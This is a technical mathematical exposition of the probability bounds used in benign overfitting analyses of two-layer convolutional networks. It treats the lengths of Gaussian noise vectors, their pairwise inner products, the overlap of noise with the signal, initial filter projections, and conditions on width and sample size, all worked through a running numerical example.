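Laurent and Massart's bounds make the thickness explicit. Since 2√(dx) is less than 2√(2dx), the upper limit d + 2√(dx) + 2x is less than (√d + √(2x))², so the length exceeds √d + √(2x) with probability at most e^{−x}. By a similar comparison, it falls below √d − √(2x) with probability at most e^{−x}, provided d is at least 6x. The length therefore satisfies the same tail bound around √d as a single Gaussian coordinate does around zero. With x = 11.3, all 400 lengths in the running example are within 4.8σ_p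 of σ_p√d. This band runs from 11.5 to 21.0 at d = 264 and from 995.2 to 1,004.8 at d = 10⁶.

Vershynin proves the same kind of bound, with an unspecified constant, for any vector with independent sub-Gaussian coordinates whose squares have mean 1. Bernstein's inequality for the squared length has a Gaussian regime and an exponential one, but the bound for the length is Gaussian throughout. This is because if a nonnegative number z differs from 1 by at least ε, then z² differs from 1 by at least max(ε, ε²). For large ε, the exponential regime applies, and its exponent is linear in the deviation of z². Since that deviation is at least ε², the bound's exponent is quadratic in ε.

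### Inner products from Bernstein's inequality

Kou and colleagues cite Bernstein's inequality for the bound 2√(d log(6n²/δ)) on the inner product of two noise vectors. The general form of that inequality contains an absolute constant, so it cannot by itself give the factor 2, but a calculation with the exact moment generating function does.

The product of two coordinates has moment generating function 1/√(1 − λ²), so the logarithm for the sum of d such products is −(d/2) log(1 − λ²). For 0 < λ < 1 this is at most (d/2)λ²/(1 − λ²), and therefore also at most (dλ²/2)/(1 − λ). This is the form that Rakhlin's lemma requires, with v² = d and b = 1. The inner product of −ξ_i and ξ_k has the same distribution, so the bound covers both signs:

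P(|⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩| ≥ √(2dx) + x) ≤ 2e^{−x}.

Kou and colleagues allow each pair a failure probability of δ/(3n²), which corresponds to x = log(6n²/δ). The threshold √(2dx) + x is at most 2√(dx) whenever d ≥ 2.92x. In the running example x is 18.4, so d = 54 is enough. For much larger d, the term x is small relative to √(2dx), and the factor 2 could be replaced by a number just above √2.

The lemma's hypothesis uses log(6n/δ) rather than log(6n²/δ), but this affects only a constant factor. Since 6n²/δ is less than (6n/δ)², the second logarithm is less than twice the first.

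### Inner products with one vector held fixed

The other proof holds ξ_k fixed and lets only ξ_i be random, as Chatterji and Long do. With Gaussian noise the inner product is then exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ_p²‖ξ_k‖², and the Gaussian tail bound gives

P(|⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩| ≥ t, given ξ_k) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ_p²‖ξ_k‖²)).

The right-hand side depends on ξ_k only through its length. If ‖ξ_k‖² is at most 3σ_p² d/2, it is at most 2 exp(−t²/(3σ_p⁴ d)). Setting this equal to δ/(3n²) and solving for t gives

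t = √3 · σ_p² √(d log(6n²/δ)).

Since √3 is about 1.73, this recovers the lemma's bound with some slack. The √3 comes from the loose upper bound on the length. In the running example, at d = 10⁶, the squared lengths are within 1% of d, and using that in the same calculation lowers the factor to about 1.42, close to the √2 of the Bernstein proof.

If any pair of vectors ξ_i and ξ_k has a large inner product, then either some vector ξ_k is too long, or some pair has a large inner product although its ξ_k is not too long. Fixing only ξ_k in the second case leaves ξ_i with its full Gaussian distribution. Conditioning on the event that all n lengths are in range would also restrict the length of ξ_i, so ξ_i would no longer be Gaussian.

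The number of events also matters, because there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs but only n vectors that might be too long. Chatterji and Long therefore apply the union bound to pairs for the inner products and to single vectors for the lengths. If they included the probability of a long vector in the bound for every pair, they would count it about n times. In the lemma of Kou and colleagues, the first part already accounts for this probability, so the inner products need no further allowance for it.

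Chatterji and Long's version of the argument uses Hoeffding's inequality in place of the Gaussian tail. On the event that no noise vector is longer than 2√d, it bounds the pairwise inner products of the noise vectors by c√(d log(n/δ)), where c is an unspecified constant. For whole examples, which also include the signal, their bound is 5‖μ‖² + c√(d log(n/δ)).

The Bernstein proof needs no information about the vectors' lengths and gives a slightly better constant. The proof that holds one vector fixed is more flexible, because that vector can have any distribution, as long as it is independent of the Gaussian vector and its length can be bounded.

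### From inner products to angles

The cosine of the angle between two noise vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. By the lemma, the product of the lengths is at least σ_p² d/2, so every cosine is at most 4√(log(6n²/δ)/d) in absolute value. This bound is of order √(log(n/δ)/d) and does not depend on the noise scale. In the running example with d = 10⁶, the inner-product bound is about 8,570 and the squared lengths are near 10⁶. The lemma's lower limit on the squared lengths is only half of that, so the cosine could be as large as 0.017, which corresponds to an angle about one degree away from perpendicular.

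A bound on the angle need not involve the lengths at all. The Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the direction of a noise vector is uniformly distributed over the sphere and independent of its length. This means that the other vector in the pair can be taken to point along the first coordinate axis. If g is a standard Gaussian vector and h is the vector of its last d − 1 coordinates, the cosine is g₁/‖g‖. For 0 < t < 1, it is at least t exactly when

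g₁ ≥ s‖h‖, with s = t/√(1 − t²).

Vershynin bounds this probability by holding h fixed. The first coordinate is independent of h, so the probability given h is at most exp(−s²‖h‖²/2). Averaging over h brings in the moment generating function of a squared Gaussian once for each of the d − 1 coordinates, now at a negative argument, and the average is (1 + s²)^{−(d−1)/2}. Since 1 + s² = 1/(1 − t²), the result is

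P(cosine ≥ t) ≤ (1 − t²)^{(d−1)/2} ≤ exp(−t²(d − 1)/2).

With the failure probability of δ/(3n²) per pair that Kou and colleagues use, every cosine is at most √(2 log(6n²/δ)/(d − 1)) in absolute value. At d = 10⁶ this bound is 0.006, just over a third of the figure from the lemma.

The table shows the bounds for three values of the dimension in the running example. The ranges for the lengths come from Laurent and Massart's inequalities with a third of δ, and the inner-product bound comes from the lemma. The last column uses the direct bound on the cosine.

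| Dimension d | Squared lengths | Lengths | Bound on inner products | Largest departure from a right angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 178 to 447 | 13.3 to 21.1 | 149 | 20.5° |
| 10,000 | 9,296 to 10,729 | 96.4 to 103.6 | 857 | 3.5° |
| 1,000,000 | 992,961 to 1,007,064 | 996.5 to 1,003.5 | 8,574 | 0.35° |

The range of lengths narrows only slightly, from a width of 7.8 at the top of the table to 7.1 at the bottom. The inner-product bound grows like √d and the squared length grows like d, so the ratio of the bound to the squared length shrinks like 1/√d and halves when the dimension quadruples.

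At d = 300 the lengths already satisfy the lemma, but the inner-product bound is about half a typical squared length. The condition d ≥ C log(n/δ) therefore guarantees both parts of the lemma, but not that the vectors are nearly perpendicular. The proofs about training need much smaller inner products, because the filter's response to one example sums the inner products of that example's noise vector with all the others.

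The distances between the noise vectors are also nearly equal. The difference of two independent noise vectors is Gaussian with variance 2σ_p² in each coordinate, so the chi-square bounds apply to it directly, and the squared distance is about 2σ_p² d. In the running example at d = 10⁶, all 79,800 distances lie between 1,408 and 1,420 with probability at least 0.99. The 400 noise vectors are therefore close to the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle.

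Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly so. Vershynin leaves it as an exercise to show that the number can grow exponentially with d when every cosine must be at most 0.01. By the bound above, if N² exp(−(0.01)²(d − 1)/2) is less than 1, then N random directions have a positive probability of meeting this requirement, so such a set exists. At d = 10⁶, N can be 70 billion.

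### The cost of controlling every pair

The number of pairs grows like n², but the bound depends on it only through log(6n²/δ), which equals log(6n/δ) + log n. Going from n events to n² therefore at most doubles the logarithm and raises the threshold by at most a factor of √2. In the running example, the logarithm rises from 12.4 to 18.4 and the threshold rises by 22%. With 4,000 examples instead of 400, there would be a hundred times as many pairs, and the bound at d = 10⁶ would rise from 8,570 to 9,590.

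The union bound might still be loose, because the inner products are dependent. If they tended to be large together, the largest could be well below the bound.

Holding one vector fixed shows that this cannot make much difference. Given ξ_1, its inner products with the other n − 1 noise vectors are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ_p‖ξ_1‖, which is about σ_p²√d. For large n, the largest of them is about √(2 log n) standard deviations from zero, or about σ_p²√(2d log n). The lemma's bound covers all the pairs, yet for large n and fixed δ it is close to 2σ_p²√(2d log n), only twice as large.

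Using all the pairs narrows the gap further. The cosines of two different pairs are independent, even if the pairs share a vector ξ_i. Given ξ_i, its cosines with ξ_j and ξ_k depend on separate random vectors, and their distribution is the same wherever ξ_i points. The three cosines among three vectors are not jointly independent, but the argument needs only pairwise independence. Let N be the number of pairs and p the probability that one cosine is at least t in absolute value. The number of pairs that reach t has mean Np and, by pairwise independence, variance at most Np. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that no pair reaches t is at most 1/(Np).

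In the running example, Np is above 100 for t = 3.2/√d, so with probability at least 0.99 some pair has a cosine of at least t. At d = 10⁶, that pair's inner product is at least about 3,200. For large n, the argument works for every t slightly below √(2 log N/d), which is about 2√(log n/d), and the union bound gives a matching upper bound. The largest inner product is therefore about 2σ_p²√(d log n), and the lemma overstates it by a factor of √2.

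This maximum also matters in compressed sensing, where the largest cosine is called the coherence. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (2011) derives the limiting distribution of the coherence, including when the number of vectors grows as fast as exp(d^β) for some β > 0.

The log(1/δ) term is also necessary. A single inner product exceeds σ_p²√(2d log(1/δ)) with probability of order δ/√(log(1/δ)), so no valid threshold can be much lower than this when δ is tiny.

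For the running example at d = 10⁶, a Gaussian approximation puts the typical largest inner product at about 4,450. The lowest threshold that holds with probability 0.99 is about 5,290, so the tightest possible inequality could lower the bound of 8,570 by a little under 40%. Since the ratio of inner product to squared length falls like 1/√d, that would reduce the dimension needed for a given ratio by a factor of about 2.6. For very large n and fixed δ, the lemma overstates the largest inner product by a factor of √2, so the dimension needed would fall by a factor of about 2.

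## Alignment of noise with the signal direction

The third part of Kou and colleagues' lemma bounds the overlap between the noise and the signal. With probability at least 1 − δ/3, every noise vector satisfies

|⟨ξ_i, μ⟩| ≤ σ_p‖μ‖ √(2 log(6n/δ)).

The inner product is exactly Gaussian, with mean zero and variance σ_p²‖μ‖², so the Gaussian tail bound gives this threshold with a failure probability of δ/(3n) per vector.

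In the running example the square root is 4.98, so no inner product exceeds 4.98‖μ‖ in absolute value. The n inner products are independent because μ is fixed and the noise vectors are independent, so we can calculate the exact threshold for the same failure probability. It is 4.46‖μ‖, so the bound is only 12% too high.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound. Rotating the coordinates so that μ points along the first axis leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, and ⟨ξ_i, μ⟩ becomes ‖μ‖ times the first coordinate of ξ_i. The other d − 1 coordinates have no effect. In contrast, the inner product of two noise vectors grows like √d, because the noise vector that takes the place of μ gets longer as d increases.

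### Three ways to measure the overlap

The component of ξ_i along μ has length |⟨ξ_i, μ⟩|/‖μ‖, which is at most 4.98σ_p in the running example.

The cosine of the angle between ξ_i and μ is this component divided by the length of the noise vector, which is about σ_p√d. The cosine is therefore at most about √(2 log(6n/δ)/d). This bound shrinks as d grows and does not depend on the signal length.

Dividing the inner product of a noise vector and the signal μ by ‖μ‖² gives the size of the noise component along μ relative to the signal. This ratio is at most σ_p√(2 log(6n/δ))/‖μ‖, a bound that shrinks as ‖μ‖ grows and does not depend on d.

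The inner product of a noise vector with the signal μ, divided by the squared noise length (about σ_p²d), is at most about ‖μ‖√(2 log(6n/δ))/(σ_p d) in absolute value. This bound decreases with d and increases with the signal length ‖μ‖.

The table gives all three for the running example, taking the squared noise length to be d.

| Signal length ‖μ‖ | Dimension d | Cosine | Inner product divided by ‖μ‖² | Inner product divided by squared noise length |
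|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 4.98 | 0.000005 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.498 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.498 | 0.00005 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.0498 | 0.0005 |

In the top row, every noise vector is within about 0.3 degrees of perpendicular to μ, yet its component along μ can be almost five times as long as μ. Raising the dimension would bring the angle closer to 90 degrees without shortening that component.

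### How long the signal must be

A trained filter's response to the signal is jγ plus its initial value and an error term, Σ_k ρ_k⟨ξ_k, μ⟩/‖ξ_k‖². Each ratio in the error term has d in the denominator, so it might seem that a large dimension makes the error negligible. But the ρ_k also grow faster in high dimensions, since their updates scale with ‖ξ_k‖², or about σ_p²d, while those of γ scale with ‖μ‖². Kou and colleagues prove that, for every filter, the sum of the positive ρ_k stays of order σ_p²d/‖μ‖² times γ throughout training. The negative ones add at most a comparable amount. The error is therefore at most of order

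(‖μ‖√log(n/δ)/(σ_p d)) · (σ_p²d/‖μ‖²) · γ = (σ_p√log(n/δ)/‖μ‖) · γ.

The dimension cancels, and what remains is the comparison with the signal's own length. To make the error a small fraction of γ, Kou and colleagues assume that

‖μ‖² ≥ Cσ_p² log(n/δ)

for a sufficiently large constant C.

The same comparison appears in a single gradient step. If a filter is active on both patches of example i, the step adds multiples of μ and ξ_i to it, with coefficients of equal size. The signal patch changes the filter's inner product with μ in proportion to ‖μ‖², and the noise patch in proportion to ⟨ξ_i, μ⟩. The noise contribution is at most half the signal contribution in every example if ‖μ‖² ≥ 8σ_p² log(6n/δ). In the running example, this condition becomes ‖μ‖ ≥ 9.96.

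The logarithm appears because the proof bounds the worst of the n examples, but the error term depends on a sum over all of them. Kou and colleagues show that the g_i stay within a constant factor of each other and that each filter is active on a constant fraction of the examples with its own label. This keeps the largest ρ_k within a constant factor of the average. The error is then at most a constant times the average of |⟨ξ_k, μ⟩| times the sum of the |ρ_k|, divided by σ_p²d. The average of |⟨ξ_k, μ⟩| is close to 0.80σ_p‖μ‖. With this argument, a signal longer than a constant times σ_p would be enough for this step.

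For benign overfitting, the condition on ‖μ‖ is redundant, up to the constant. Kou and colleagues prove benign overfitting when n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ_p⁴d, and they also assume that d is at least a constant times n² log(nm/δ). Together, these imply that ‖μ‖² is at least a constant times σ_p²√(n log(nm/δ)). Their conditions on the sample size make n larger than log(n/δ), so ‖μ‖² is also at least a constant times σ_p² log(n/δ). The condition on ‖μ‖ therefore matters only for the theorem's result on harmful overfitting, where it excludes the weakest signals.

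The simulation also suggests that the explicit requirement is stricter than necessary. With 20 examples and δ = 0.01, keeping every inner product below ‖μ‖²/2 would require a signal length ‖μ‖ of about 8.7. The simulation reached the lowest possible test error with ‖μ‖ = 5, where the largest of the 20 inner products is typically about 0.42‖μ‖².

### Projecting the noise away from the signal

Cao and colleagues don't need this kind of lower bound on ‖μ‖ because their noise has no component along μ. In the rotated coordinates, the first coordinate of every noise vector is zero and the other d − 1 are still independent Gaussians. The bounds on lengths and pairwise inner products hold with d − 1 in place of d, which makes almost no difference when d is in the hundreds or more.

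The projection simplifies the proof by removing the overlap terms from a filter's responses to both the signal and the noise vectors. With isotropic noise, each of the n signal patches can raise or lower ⟨w, ξ_i⟩ by an amount proportional to |⟨ξ_i, μ⟩|. Kou and colleagues have to show that these changes cannot deactivate a filter that is active on ξ_i and is still memorizing it. The contribution from ξ_i itself is proportional to ‖ξ_i‖², which is at least σ_p²d/2. It outweighs the contributions from the signal patches if d is at least a constant times n(‖μ‖/σ_p)√log(n/δ). The theorem's other conditions on d, one of which is d ≥ Cn‖μ‖²/σ_p² up to a logarithm, already imply this, so here the overlap only makes the proof longer.

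What the projection hides is that a short signal can be hard to use even for a network that has learned it perfectly. Suppose that every positive filter equals μ and every negative filter equals −μ. For the ReLU, φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so the output on a new example with true label ŷ is

ŷ‖μ‖² + ⟨μ, ξ⟩.

The network misclassifies the example when the noise term has the opposite sign to ŷ and exceeds ‖μ‖² in absolute value. With isotropic noise, the probability of this is 16% if ‖μ‖ = σ_p and 0.13% if ‖μ‖ = 3σ_p. With projected noise, it never happens, however short the signal is.

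The projection also makes the noise distribution depend on μ. In the dog picture example, the grass would have to contain no trace of the pattern that identifies the dog.

This does not undermine Cao and colleagues' result on benign overfitting. The result assumes that n(‖μ‖/(σ_p√d))^q is at least of constant order, for a power q > 2, and that d is at least of order n⁴, both up to logarithmic factors. Together, these conditions imply that ‖μ‖ is at least of order n^{3/2}σ_p. The signal is therefore far longer than the component that the projection removes, which has a typical length of σ_p.

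### The signal in the additive model

In the additive model, x_i = ŷ_iμ + ξ_i, the overlap of signal and noise affects every inner product between examples. Chatterji and Long work with the vectors z_i = y_i x_i, which a linear classifier fits correctly when its inner product with each of them is positive. They show that, with high probability,

‖μ‖²/2 < ⟨μ, z_i⟩ < 3‖μ‖²/2

for every correctly labelled example, and

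−3‖μ‖²/2 < ⟨μ, z_i⟩ < −‖μ‖²/2

for every example with a flipped label.

The proof starts with the true label ŷ_i, for which the inner product ⟨μ, ŷ_i x_i⟩ equals ‖μ‖² + ŷ_i⟨μ, ξ_i⟩. By the general Hoeffding inequality, the second term exceeds ‖μ‖²/2 in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−c‖μ‖²), for some constant c > 0. This bound is below δ/(6n) if ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ), the same condition as in the patch model. The condition contains no σ_p because Chatterji and Long fix the scale of the noise. Flipping the label only reverses the sign of the inner product.

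Chatterji and Long take these steps in the opposite order. They condition on which labels are flipped and treat the noise as still having mean zero. But they also allow an adversary to choose the flipped labels after seeing the inputs, so the noise in the correctly labelled examples need not have mean zero. Bounding the inner products before flipping any labels avoids this problem.

These bounds determine how training changes the classifier's inner product with μ. Chatterji and Long use the exponential loss, for which each example's effect on a gradient step is proportional to its loss. Per unit of loss, a correctly labelled example raises the inner product by at least ‖μ‖²/2, and a flipped one lowers it by at most 3‖μ‖²/2, which is three times as much. The inner product therefore increases at every step if the flipped examples account for less than a quarter of the total loss. The factor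 of three shrinks as the signal gets longer. At ‖μ‖ = 50 in the running example, every ⟨μ, z_i⟩ is within 10% of ±‖μ‖², and the factor is about 1.2.

In this model, the test error can be close to zero only if ‖μ‖ is large compared with the noise scale. Frei and colleagues cite a result of Giraud and Verzelen that, for standard Gaussian noise and no flipped labels, the best achievable test error is at least c exp(−c′ min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)) for some positive constants c and c′. This lower bound does not require the factor log(n/δ), which again comes from controlling every training example. Chatterji and Long suggest that a case analysis might weaken or remove their condition, since a weaker error bound is enough when ‖μ‖ is small.

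The signal also enters the inner products between examples. Write s_i = 1 for a correctly labelled example and s_i = −1 for a flipped one. Then

⟨z_i, z_k⟩ = s_i s_k‖μ‖² + s_i y_k⟨μ, ξ_k⟩ + s_k y_i⟨μ, ξ_i⟩ + y_i y_k⟨ξ_i, ξ_k⟩.

Each of the two middle terms is at most ‖μ‖²/2 in absolute value, so the signal contributes at most 2‖μ‖² in total. Chatterji and Long's bound has 5‖μ‖² instead, because they use the looser estimate |⟨μ, z_i⟩| ≤ 2‖μ‖² and count part of the signal more than once. The difference affects only constants, but the term of order ‖μ‖² cannot be removed, because s_i s_k‖μ‖² is fixed once we know which labels are flipped.

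In the running example with d = 10⁶ and ‖μ‖ = 10, the signal contributes at most 200, far below the bound of 8,570 on the inner product of two noise vectors. The fixed term ‖μ‖² alone exceeds that bound once ‖μ‖ reaches about 93.

This term is positive for two correctly labelled examples, so fitting one helps to fit the other, and negative for a correctly labelled and a flipped example, so fitting one makes the other harder to fit. Chatterji and Long bound only its absolute value, so they treat the helpful overlaps as if they were harmful. Over n examples, these terms can sum to order n‖μ‖², so Chatterji and Long also require d to be at least a constant times n‖μ‖².

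## Initial weights, label counts and active neurons

The bounds so far put conditions on the dimension and the signal length. The proofs about training also need bounds on the initial weights and on how many examples or filters fall into certain groups. These additional bounds put conditions on the sample size n and the width m. Kou and colleagues prove them in six short lemmas, each with its own failure probability δ.

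### Upper bounds on the initial projections

The squared length of an initial filter w(0) behaves like that of a noise vector, with σ_0 in place of σ_p. By the same chi-square calculation, 315 dimensions are enough to keep the squared lengths of all 1,200 filters in the running example between σ_0²d/2 and 3σ_0²d/2.

For the inner products with the signal and the noise, Kou and colleagues show that every initial filter satisfies

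|⟨w(0), μ⟩| ≤ σ_0‖μ‖ √(2 log(12m/δ)),

|⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩| ≤ 2σ_0σ_p √(d log(12mn/δ)).

Both follow from the Gaussian tail bound. For the second, we hold ξ_i fixed and use the bound σ_p√(3d/2) on its length. Unlike with pairs of noise vectors, we can safely condition on all n noise lengths being in range, because the filters are independent of the training data.

In the running example the limits are 5.2σ_0‖μ‖ and 8.8σ_0σ_p√d. They grow only like the square root of a logarithm in m and n, so they barely restrict m or n, but they do restrict σ_0. Kou and colleagues' proof needs every initial inner product to be at most 1/24, which is small compared with the 2 or more that the coefficients ρ_i of active filters reach early in training. At d = 10⁶ and ‖μ‖ = 10, the limits guarantee that the inner products are this small if σ_0 is at most about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

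Lowering σ_0 shrinks every projection without changing its sign, so the counts of active filters depend on m and n, not on σ_0.

### The largest projection over m filters

Cao and colleagues also need some initial projections to be large enough. Their activation function has slope qz^{q−1} at z > 0, with q > 2, so a filter changes very little if its inner product with the signal is tiny. The largest initial projection grows fastest. If it is at least of order σ_0‖μ‖, its filter learns the signal in mη⁻¹σ_0^{−(q−2)}‖μ‖^{−q} steps, up to logarithmic factors.

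To prove this, fix a sign j. For each of the m filters of that sign, j⟨w(0), μ⟩ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_0‖μ‖, so it exceeds σ_0‖μ‖/2 with probability 0.31. The filters are independent, so the probability that all m of them fall short is

0.69^m ≈ exp(−0.37m).

This has to hold for both signs. If we allow a total failure probability of δ/6, as Kou and colleagues do, the condition is m ≥ 2.7 log(12/δ), or 20 filters in the running example. Both papers write the exponent as 2m. It should be m, because the maximum is over the m filters of one sign, but the error changes only the constant.

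The lemma makes a similar statement about the noise: for every example i and both signs j, the largest j⟨w(0), ξ_i⟩ is at least σ_0σ_p√d/4. With ξ_i fixed and its squared length at least σ_p²d/2, a single filter falls short with probability at most 0.64. All m fall short with probability at most 0.64^m, but now there are 2n such events instead of two. The union bound gives 2n · 0.64^m, which is below δ/6 when

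m ≥ 2.3 log(12n/δ).

In the running example, 30 filters are enough. Both papers state the lemma with only m ≥ C log(1/δ), which is enough for the signal but not for all n noise vectors at once. Their theorems are unaffected because Kou and colleagues assume m ≥ C log(n/δ) in their main condition, and Cao and colleagues assume that m is at least a power of log d, where d is at least of order n⁴.

The dependence on log n is unavoidable. For a given example and sign, all m projections are negative with probability 2^{−m}. If the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular, a Gaussian filter's inner products with them would be independent, and the probability that all m projections are negative for at least one of n examples would be 1 − (1 − 2^{−m})^n. With 10 filters and 10,000 examples, this probability is above 0.9999. To keep it below δ, m must be at least about log₂(n/δ).

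Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, found the same dependence for a network whose second layer is also randomly initialized and trained. A neuron helps to fit example i from the start if it is active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the label, which happens with probability 1/4. The probability that some example has no such neuron is therefore at most n(3/4)^p for p neurons, and p ≥ 4 log(n/ε) brings it below ε. They also state that p must exceed 3 log(n/ε) − 2, but the calculation in their proof supports only log₂(n/ε) − 2, or about 1.44 log(n/ε) − 2, which is still of order log n.

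### Label counts and wrong labels

The remaining bounds all come from Hoeffding's inequality, and the simplest is for the label counts. Each observed label is +1 with probability one half, even when some labels are flipped, and the labels of different examples are unconditionally independent. If n ≥ 8 log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ each label appears on between n/4 and 3n/4 examples. In the running example, n ≥ 48 would be enough.

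The number of flipped labels is also a sum of independent variables. Kou and colleagues show that it lies within √((n/2) log(4/δ)) of its mean pn, where p is now the probability of a flip. For p = 0.1 and n = 400, the mean is 40. Hoeffding's inequality puts the count between 8 and 72 with probability 0.99, and Bernstein's inequality for bounded variables narrows the range to between 19 and 61.

The proof has to compare the numbers of correctly labelled and flipped examples within each class, not just in total. This is because a filter with a positive inner product with μ is active only on signal patches of examples whose true label is +1. Among these, the correctly labelled examples raise γ and the flipped ones lower it. Hoeffding's inequality shows that each of these counts is within √((n/2) log(8/δ)) of its mean. In the running example with p = 0.1, each class then contains at least 144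 correctly labelled examples and at most 56 flipped ones. So γ is certain to rise if the loss slopes g_i of any two examples differ by a factor of at most about 2.5.

Kou and colleagues' proof only guarantees a factor of e⁵, or about 148. With that factor, their argument requires

p < 1/(2(1 + e⁵)) and n ≥ 8(1 + e⁵)² log(8/δ).

For δ = 0.01, this requires about 1.2 million examples, with at most one wrong label in 300. The theorem is stated with unspecified constants instead of these numbers. The 400 examples in the running example satisfy the explicit conditions of the counting lemmas, but not all the conditions the proof needs when labels can be wrong. Without flipped labels, γ cannot decrease, so this requirement does not apply.

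### Active filters and active examples

An example can be memorized only by filters that are active on its noise vector. To count these, fix ξ_i and y_i and look at the m filters of sign y_i. They are independent, and by symmetry each is active with probability one half, whatever ξ_i is. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of active filters differs from one half by more than 0.1 with probability at most 2 exp(−m/50). A union bound over the n examples then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every example has at least 0.4m active filters of the matching sign if

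m ≥ 50 log(2n/δ).

This is where the minimum of 565 filters in the running example comes from. Exact binomial probabilities would lower it to about 400.

Dana and colleagues need far fewer neurons because their proof requires only one active neuron per example. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, with the squared loss. They assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular and that each output weight starts at least as large as the length of its neuron's weight vector. Under these assumptions, an example that starts with a correctly activated neuron always keeps at least one active neuron, and the training loss converges to zero, but they prove nothing about the error on new data.

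Kou and colleagues need a constant fraction because they compare how fast the network memorizes different examples. Summed over the filters of matching sign, the coefficients for example i grow in proportion to the number of active filters, to g_i and to ‖ξ_i‖². When the network has fitted example i better than example k by a certain margin, the proof must show that k catches up. In the worst case, all m filters are active on i and only 0.4m on k, which favors i by a factor of 2.5. The margin makes g_i at most 0.31 times g_k, so the product of the two ratios is at most 0.78 and the coefficients for k still grow faster.

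That allows ‖ξ_i‖² to be up to 1.28 times ‖ξ_k‖². The interval from σ_p²d/2 to 3σ_p²d/2 would allow a factor of three, so this step relies on the narrower range that larger dimensions provide. In the running example, 5,000 dimensions are enough because they keep every squared length within 10% of its mean.

The fraction 0.4 is a compromise between a small minimum width and loose conditions on wrong labels. Requiring only a quarter of the filters to be active would reduce the minimum width from 565 to 91, but example i could then have up to four times as many active filters as another example. The proof would have to allow a larger margin between examples, and therefore a larger ratio between their loss slopes, which would make the conditions on wrong labels even stricter.

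The last count reverses the roles. Fix a filter of sign j and count the examples that have label j and a noise vector on which the filter is active. The examples are independent, and the label and noise of each are independent too, so each example qualifies with probability 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that fewer than n/8 of them qualify by 2 exp(−n/32). A union bound over the 2m filters gives the condition

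n ≥ 32 log(4m/δ),

which is 397 in the running example. Hoeffding's inequality is looser here, because the events have probability 1/4 instead of one half. Minimizing the exact exponential-moment bound would reduce the requirement to 243 examples.

This count ensures that every filter memorizes a constant fraction of the examples with its own label. Kou and colleagues use it to relate each filter's coefficient γ to the sum of its positive ρ_i.

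### Which sample sizes and widths are compatible

The minimum width depends on the sample size n, and the minimum sample size depends on the width m, so the two conditions must hold at the same time, as they do in the running example. Solving the second condition for m gives an upper limit on the width, m ≤ (δ/4) exp(n/32). The table shows the limits for δ = 0.01.

| Sample size n | Minimum width m | Maximum width m |
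|---|---|---|
| 100 | 496 | none allowed |
| 300 | 551 | 29 |
| 400 | 565 | 670 |
| 500 | 576 | about 15,000 |
| 1,000 | 611 | about 9 × 10¹⁰ |

With 100 examples no width works, since even one filter per sign would require 192 examples. Sharper inequalities would not help, because a given filter has an expected 25 qualifying examples and fewer than 12.5 with probability 0.001, so about one of 1,200 filters would have fewer than 12.5. The smallest sample size at which some width satisfies both conditions is 395. The range of such widths is narrow just above this size and widens exponentially as n grows.

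Similarly, the condition on m limits the sample size to (δ/2) exp(m/50), which is 813 for 600 filters. Kou and colleagues summarize the two limits by saying that neither m nor n can be exponentially large in the other. Each example has probability 2^{−m} of having no active filter of the right sign, so this would happen to some example if there were exponentially many. With exponentially many filters, some filter would be active on no example with its own label, since each filter has probability (3/4)^n of this.

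A shortage of filters is the more serious problem because it can keep the network from memorizing a mislabelled example. A few idle filters in a very wide network hardly affect the output, which averages over all the filters. The proof excludes them because it tracks each filter separately. Frei and colleagues need no condition on the width. Their network uses a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope is positive everywhere, so every filter responds to every example.

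Cao and colleagues restrict the width m much more severely, through their condition on the dimension d. For q = 3, d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴, up to logarithmic factors. With n = 400 and m = 600, m⁴n⁴ is about 3 × 10²¹. In Kou and colleagues' condition on d, the width appears only inside a logarithm.

Kou and colleagues' simulation shows that a network can fit its data even when the counts fall below their bounds. With 20 examples and ten filters per sign, we would expect three or four examples to have fewer than 0.4m active filters of the matching sign, and about two of the 20 filters to be active on fewer than n/8 examples with their own label. The training loss still fell below 0.01 at every dimension and signal length they tried.

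## When the bounds may be applied: before training, during it and at test time

Every tail bound so far concerns two independent vectors: two noise vectors, a noise vector and μ, or an initial filter and a noise vector. The first gradient step adds multiples of the training noise vectors to the filters, so the filters are no longer independent of those vectors. From then on, ⟨w(t), ξ_i⟩ is not Gaussian, and a tail bound for a fixed w does not apply to it.

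### One step is enough

A linear classifier shows how badly such a bound can fail. Suppose for the moment that the examples consist of noise alone and that the weights start at zero. Every loss slope g_i is then one half, and the first gradient step moves the weights to a multiple of

w = Σ_k y_k ξ_k.

The inner product of w with y_i ξ_i is

⟨w, y_i ξ_i⟩ = ‖ξ_i‖² + Σ_{k≠i} y_i y_k ⟨ξ_k, ξ_i⟩.

The first term is about σ_p²d. The sum has n − 1 terms of random sign, each of typical size σ_p²√d, so it is of order σ_p²√(nd).

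If w were independent of ξ_i, the large first term would be missing. Since the length of w is about σ_p√(nd), the inner product would be Gaussian with standard deviation about σ_p²√(nd), which is 20,000 in the running example with d = 10⁶. A union bound over the 400 examples would then put every inner product below 95,000 with probability 0.99. The actual inner products are all above 890,000 with probability at least 0.99. Their typical value of a million is 50 standard deviations from zero, and the Gaussian bound would give a value that large a probability of at most 2e^{−1250}.

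A bound that holds simultaneously for all weight vectors would also cover trained weights, but it cannot be tighter than ‖w‖‖ξ_i‖ because w could point along ξ_i. Here ‖w‖‖ξ_i‖ is about 20 million, which is twenty times too high. The signal-noise decomposition gives the right size because it separates the contribution of ξ_i from those of the other noise vectors.

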